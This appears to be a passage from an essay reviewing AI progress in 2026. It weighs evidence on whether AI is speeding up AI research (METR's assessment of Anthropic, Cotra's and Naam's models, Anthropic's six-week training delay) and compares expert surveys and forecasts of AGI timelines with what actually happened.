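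METR's horizons are less informative, because the old test could not measure the strongest models after May. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete half the time doubled in about five months between March and October. That rate is between the forecast's faster and slower rates, but it was measured on different tasks and there is no earlier trend to compare it with. So the forecast for 2027 could still be right, although the slowdown has not come as early as its reasoning implied.

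Continued progress doesn't refute Ord's claim about reinforcement learning, because larger pretraining runs, better methods, research done by AI or more computation while answering could have made up for its weaker returns. Ord expected developers to rely increasingly on computation while answering. Users have to pay for that computation every time, but its cost is falling. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's AI chips grew only 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity grows a hundredfold in about three years, although much of it will serve additional users instead of giving each task more computation. Fogelson and colleagues also note that returns to extra computation have diminished sharply on METR's tasks.

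### Deliberate delay

Developers could also choose to slow down even if they have the chips and money to continue. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He gave AI's rapid progress since about the summer as one reason.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A reader commented on the post that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities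 to safety work, which could slow the company for longer than the delay.

The six-week training delay will probably have little effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. A figure well below six weeks is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. The scaling law also implies a small effect. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about 20% in six weeks, which removes only about 3% of the removable loss even with the higher exponent.

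A much longer slowdown would have a larger effect. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead while AI progress continued elsewhere.

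## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would matter less if AI could take over more of the research that improves AI. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (Tom's Hardware). In response to such figures, some observers think fully automated research is on the way and could rapidly accelerate progress, while others see a mundane extension of existing software, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research.

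### Three steps of the feedback loop

The argument for acceleration rests on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into three steps:

1. A more capable model supplies more research labour. This step fails if models improve on benchmarks but not at the work researchers need, such as choosing experiments.
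2. More labour increases the total research effort. This step fails if the company lacks the chips to test the extra ideas.
3. More effort produces a more capable model. This step weakens as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips only if the three steps are strong enough together. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through extra research, to a further improvement m times as large. If m is 0.5, an improvement of one unit leads to further improvements of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to one more unit. If m is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until m falls below 1.

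AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if the pace then stops rising.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Much of the evidence on acceleration comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or variants of it. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which combines results from easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Take three models and an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1:

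| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 50% | 4 |

The easy benchmark separates A from B, and the hard one separates B from C. Together they place C four units above A. The real index does this for many models and benchmarks at once, using the values that best fit all the scores.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Growth rates are easier to compare, but calling 14 points a year twice as fast as seven still assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

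Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and checking how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to have caused the speed-up.

That speed-up is poor evidence of a feedback loop, because a new method can raise the rate of progress once without making it rise again. A self-reinforcing loop should make the yearly gain grow, but the best ECI score has climbed at a steady rate since reasoning models arrived.

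### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The public index leaves out models that companies use internally but haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data about some of these models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

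METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
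| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading.

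A single large jump with Claude Mythos could also explain part of the increase. *Over eight months of progress in two* equated the Mythos leap to nearly three doublings of METR's time horizon in two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a one-time leap with no change in the underlying pace, but argues that a leap alone cannot explain the unreleased models, which continue the faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a leap followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline suggests.

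METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI by itself would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which led them to bring their forecasts forward. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

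Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold details that could help competitors develop AI faster. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

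METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's public statement was more modest than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that Anthropic invented the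 acceleration to impress investors.

### How much faster researchers work

Benchmark scores show the result of faster research but not what the researchers gained from AI. METR tried to measure this gain directly in a pilot experiment, which METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All of them had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

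People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task avoids a problem that spoiled METR's earlier trial, in which developers refused to do some of their own work without AI. Random assignment also makes it less likely that the better researchers chose the better model.

But the pilot covers only one task, and METR published it as an unpolished research note. Running time is quick to measure, and somebody had already decided that the script was worth speeding up. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds people up compared with working without AI.

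On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most affected users of Anthropic's coding agent went back to the weaker Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of work developers merged into their projects barely changed. Adopting a coding agent did increase the amount of merged work, but five other model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase.

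The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so Hua's developers probably lost less than METR's participants gained. Other people also have to review code before it is merged, and Chen and Stratton found that agents caused delays in review. Developers who write code faster don't get more of it merged if their reviewers are already too busy.

Companies' internal figures look far more impressive. In a recurring test at Anthropic, new models try to make training code run faster. Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In one of the short papers in METR's *Notes*,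 Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Another of the notes reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which shows why code volume can mislead.

So AI has increased the supply of research labour, but how much depends heavily on what counts as labour. The increase is largest for work that a computer can score.

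### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She had not worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic or seen the redacted parts. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If methods supplied half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
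2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5. With experiment computing unchanged, labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase.

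Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But self-reports are weak evidence, and so is a calculation that depends so heavily on its assumptions. METR's pilot also matters less under the same model, because if AI made all research labour 1.8 times faster and the computing power for experiments stayed the same, discoveries would come only about 1.3 times faster.

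A tenfold increase in this sense is more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, with no extra colleagues to coordinate. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely under a similar definition, which requires meetings and thinking to speed up as much as coding.

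Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds, and her "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each advance that would once have taken a year. The first advance takes six months, the second takes three months, and the third takes six weeks. However many such advances superintelligence requires, they would all fit within 12 months. If the pace rises by only 10% after each advance, they could take up to five and a half years. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, 12 months bring only two years' worth of progress.

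For the extrapolation to hold, better models must therefore keep increasing research labour by large factors, and the extra labour must keep producing progress even though ideas get harder to find and computing for experiments grows more slowly than labour. Davidson's own simple model also reaches superintelligence in about a year, according to Lifland and colleagues, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. METR's finding that progress has doubled does not establish that they can, and Davidson thinks it "still could go either way".

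### Naam's objections

In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate would put m between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simple model above, so one unit of improvement would eventually lead to only 0.11 to 0.25 more.

Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also points to OpenAI's internal success rates as a sign that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is weak in practice.

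Cotra's calculation also accounts for new ideas getting harder to find, but she expects AI's contribution to grow fast enough to overcome this. Naam's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration looks weaker after METR's report, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, since a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress for a while. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

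### Choosing directions and running experiments

A shortage of good ideas may still slow researchers who no longer have to write much code. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Owen (2026) also concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Human researchers can supply the direction for now, but as AI does more of the other work, progress depends more on how quickly they can choose well.

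Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. If a research project takes one day of coding and one day of waiting for a training run, instant coding only doubles its pace. A better researcher might need fewer runs or learn more from small ones. But Davidson notes that some useful methods may work only at large scale, and finding them would take larger training runs as well as more labour.

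On an extreme version of this view, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this out, because labour sped up while the growth of computing power did not. But METR's public conclusion is about computing power for training models, and the company could still have devoted far more computing power to experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by a Claude model, summarises a post that makes this objection. The post assumes that research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45, and that a company whose researchers become more productive will increase both by the same factor. On these assumptions, 45% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI came from computing power. AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%, which would mean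 that AI alone makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times.

The post acknowledges a weakness in this calculation, which assumes that extra computing power stays equally expensive however much Anthropic buys or diverts from other uses. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing power, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But an Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that experiments are at least part of the constraint.

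Growing revenue could relieve the shortage by paying for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that apparent acceleration came from Anthropic making up a larger share of the total, because its revenue was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold. New chips also take time to make and install, so software can create a shortage faster than revenue can relieve it.

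The step from more labour to more total research effort has the weakest public evidence of Davidson's three. METR's pilot and Anthropic's internal tests measure changes in labour, and decades of AI research show that more effort produces better models, though further gains take increasing effort. But no published experiment has increased research labour at a leading company while holding its experimental computing fixed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

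## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet measure how strongly AI's contribution to AI research compounds, so forecasts of where it will lead depend heavily on judgement. The best-known forecasts come from people who run AI companies or study AI timelines full time. Surveys reach a much wider group of experts, who have typically given dates decades later.

### Surveys of AI researchers

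*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' fourth survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, from December 2024. Earlier rounds surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

In the 2023 round, the answers depended heavily on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported, a 10% chance within about three years. But their 50% date for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the timing.

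The headline dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%.

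For its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates. About three quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. This result is compatible with forecasts of early arrival, because researchers may soon find better approaches. Hassabis, for example, thinks new ideas may be necessary but still expects human-level AI within a few years. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models were only about six months old when the report came out.

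### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

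The panel's tenth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's possible benefits. The eighth, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its definition of AGI, a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

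- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the date is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

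Multiplying each date's probability by the 80% puts the experts' overall chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

Forecasts of what a panel will say can also be misread as probabilities of the events themselves. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that description, the average answer would be 23%, but nobody would expect it to be the majority view.

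The panel's forecasts of AI's importance rose only modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. FRI uses a scale on which level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give level 8 a 35% chance and levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance.

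### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. The OECD calls all four scenarios plausible, so they are better suited to testing whether a policy would work in very different futures than to predicting which one will happen. Progress since the paper came out is evidence that AI had not already stalled by then, but it could still stall before 2030.

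### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, but his benchmark forecasts were also too low. The table below includes his figures, FRI's and one result from the AI Impacts survey.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
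|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (LEAP medians) | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
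| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | about 2054 | 2026 |

Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the September score isn't strictly comparable with Todd's forecast. But AI had passed his end-of-2026 figure a year early, before the corrections.

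The time-horizon forecasts show how fast the experts assumed progress would be. The best measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. To reach the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, it would have to double 1.2 times in just over eight months, or once every seven months. That was METR's long-run rate, although horizons had grown faster since 2023. METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed.

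The same experts were much more cautious about later years. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts therefore expected growth to slow well below that rate. That could still happen, but by May the horizon was already less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours.

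The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. The 2023 round had given a similar date, about 27 years away, or roughly 2050. On the LEAP panel, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2027, and Murphy and colleagues report a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, with OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to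 predict AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters had also underestimated an earlier advance in mathematics, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 FRI tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

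Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

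Cotra's January forecast implied that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, would double about every five months. Her March forecast implied a doubling about every three months. The evidence for the change was thin, because METR's test could barely measure models as strong as Opus 4.6. By November, Faisal reported that AI could finish tasks that take a working week, or about 40 hours. Cotra was therefore right to raise her forecast, but whether the horizon will pass 100 hours is unclear.

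### Forecasts that were too fast

Surveys tend to produce cautious forecasts, while the news tends to repeat bold ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By 4 September it had settled five of its 11, and four of those had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
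- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The list is too short and selective to give a meaningful success rate. Amodei was wrong about the date, but by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Hinton's error was larger, because radiologists do more than read scans, and a forecast can be right about one task but still wrong about the whole job.

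Careful forecasters have also overestimated progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast, and it wasn't. He thought most ways of reaching full automation by then would require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. In 2025 some forecasters moved their predicted dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, so opinion has not shifted steadily towards earlier dates.

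The scenario *AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress overall than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

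AI has not had the large effects on employment and economic output that some people expected. Todd and most other forecasters predicted this correctly. AI revenue can exceed expectations and still have little effect on the wider economy, because even $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's forecasts. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), he correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still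 compete independently.

### Current forecasts and what they define

Several well-known forecasters gave new dates in autumn 2026. The dates aren't directly comparable, because each forecaster has a different achievement in mind.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Achievement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown |
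| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | About 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
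| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | About 40% by 2050 |

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply within a few months. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had moved its dates only slightly earlier. The milestone in that update was an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point and still need people to choose its research directions. The November update by Lifland and colleagues concerns a harder milestone, AI that can replace the best researchers. Previously, even the group member who expected this soonest had given it only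 a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had in the same month brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

Legg's forecast describes a much less capable system than the AI Futures Project's, though the two sound similar. By minimal AGI he means AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is far easier than beating top experts. His view has been unusually stable. In 2023 he told Patel there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. Digg's report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* describes the new 65% figure as provisional.

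Hassabis sets a higher standard than Legg, his colleague at Google DeepMind. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree even after accounting for their different definitions. They forecast similar abilities, AI better than any human expert and AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, but Erdil gives about a 20% chance before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives 35% to 65% before 2028. Erdil's figure requires an intelligence explosion, so it excludes slower routes to the same ability. His date of 2040 is for full automation, which requires AI to take over whole jobs as well as pass tests of ability.

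The LEAP experts' answers are the oldest in the table. They predate the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, so the experts may have changed their forecast dates since. The panel probably still contains more disagreement than the other forecasts in the table, which come mostly from people whose careers are in AI.

### How much to infer from a run of underestimates

Todd's review could suggest a simple rule, that AI progress will arrive sooner than most experts forecast. How far anyone can rely on that rule depends on how many independent mistakes the forecasters made. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about a general bias as this number of independent errors:

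n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecast errors with a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent errors. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but it is probably high. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems all involve mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Several of the forecasts also date from 2025 and share a cause of error. Todd explains that nobody knew then whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends.

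The scored forecasts also cover a biased sample of the tasks AI might do. Reviewers can score a forecast only when its result is clear, so their reviews include many tasks that are easy to check and few that require judgement. If experts had greatly overestimated AI's progress at choosing research directions, these reviews would not have shown it.

AI use and revenue are better evidence of a wider pattern, because they aren't measured by benchmarks. Both were higher than expected, but by much less than the mathematics results. AI assisted with about 1.4 times the expected share of work, and revenue passed the superforecasters' year-end figure about five months early. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment and total output. Forecasters therefore seem to underestimate AI most on tests of ability and less on its use in the economy.

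This record is a good reason to expect scores on checkable tasks to rise sooner than a typical survey predicts, but a much weaker reason to expect whole jobs to be automated sooner by the same amount. Nardo adds that politics, economics and culture increasingly shape what happens with AI, and even the best AI forecasters have a poor record on these subjects.

How much to correct a forecast also depends on who made it. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts still expected time horizons to grow at the older, slower rate, which was a clear reason to adjust their near-term figures. Todd says he had corrected his own errors by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project has already moved its dates earlier because of evidence that AI is speeding up research. Moving their dates earlier again because experts used to underestimate the pace of progress would count much of the same evidence twice.
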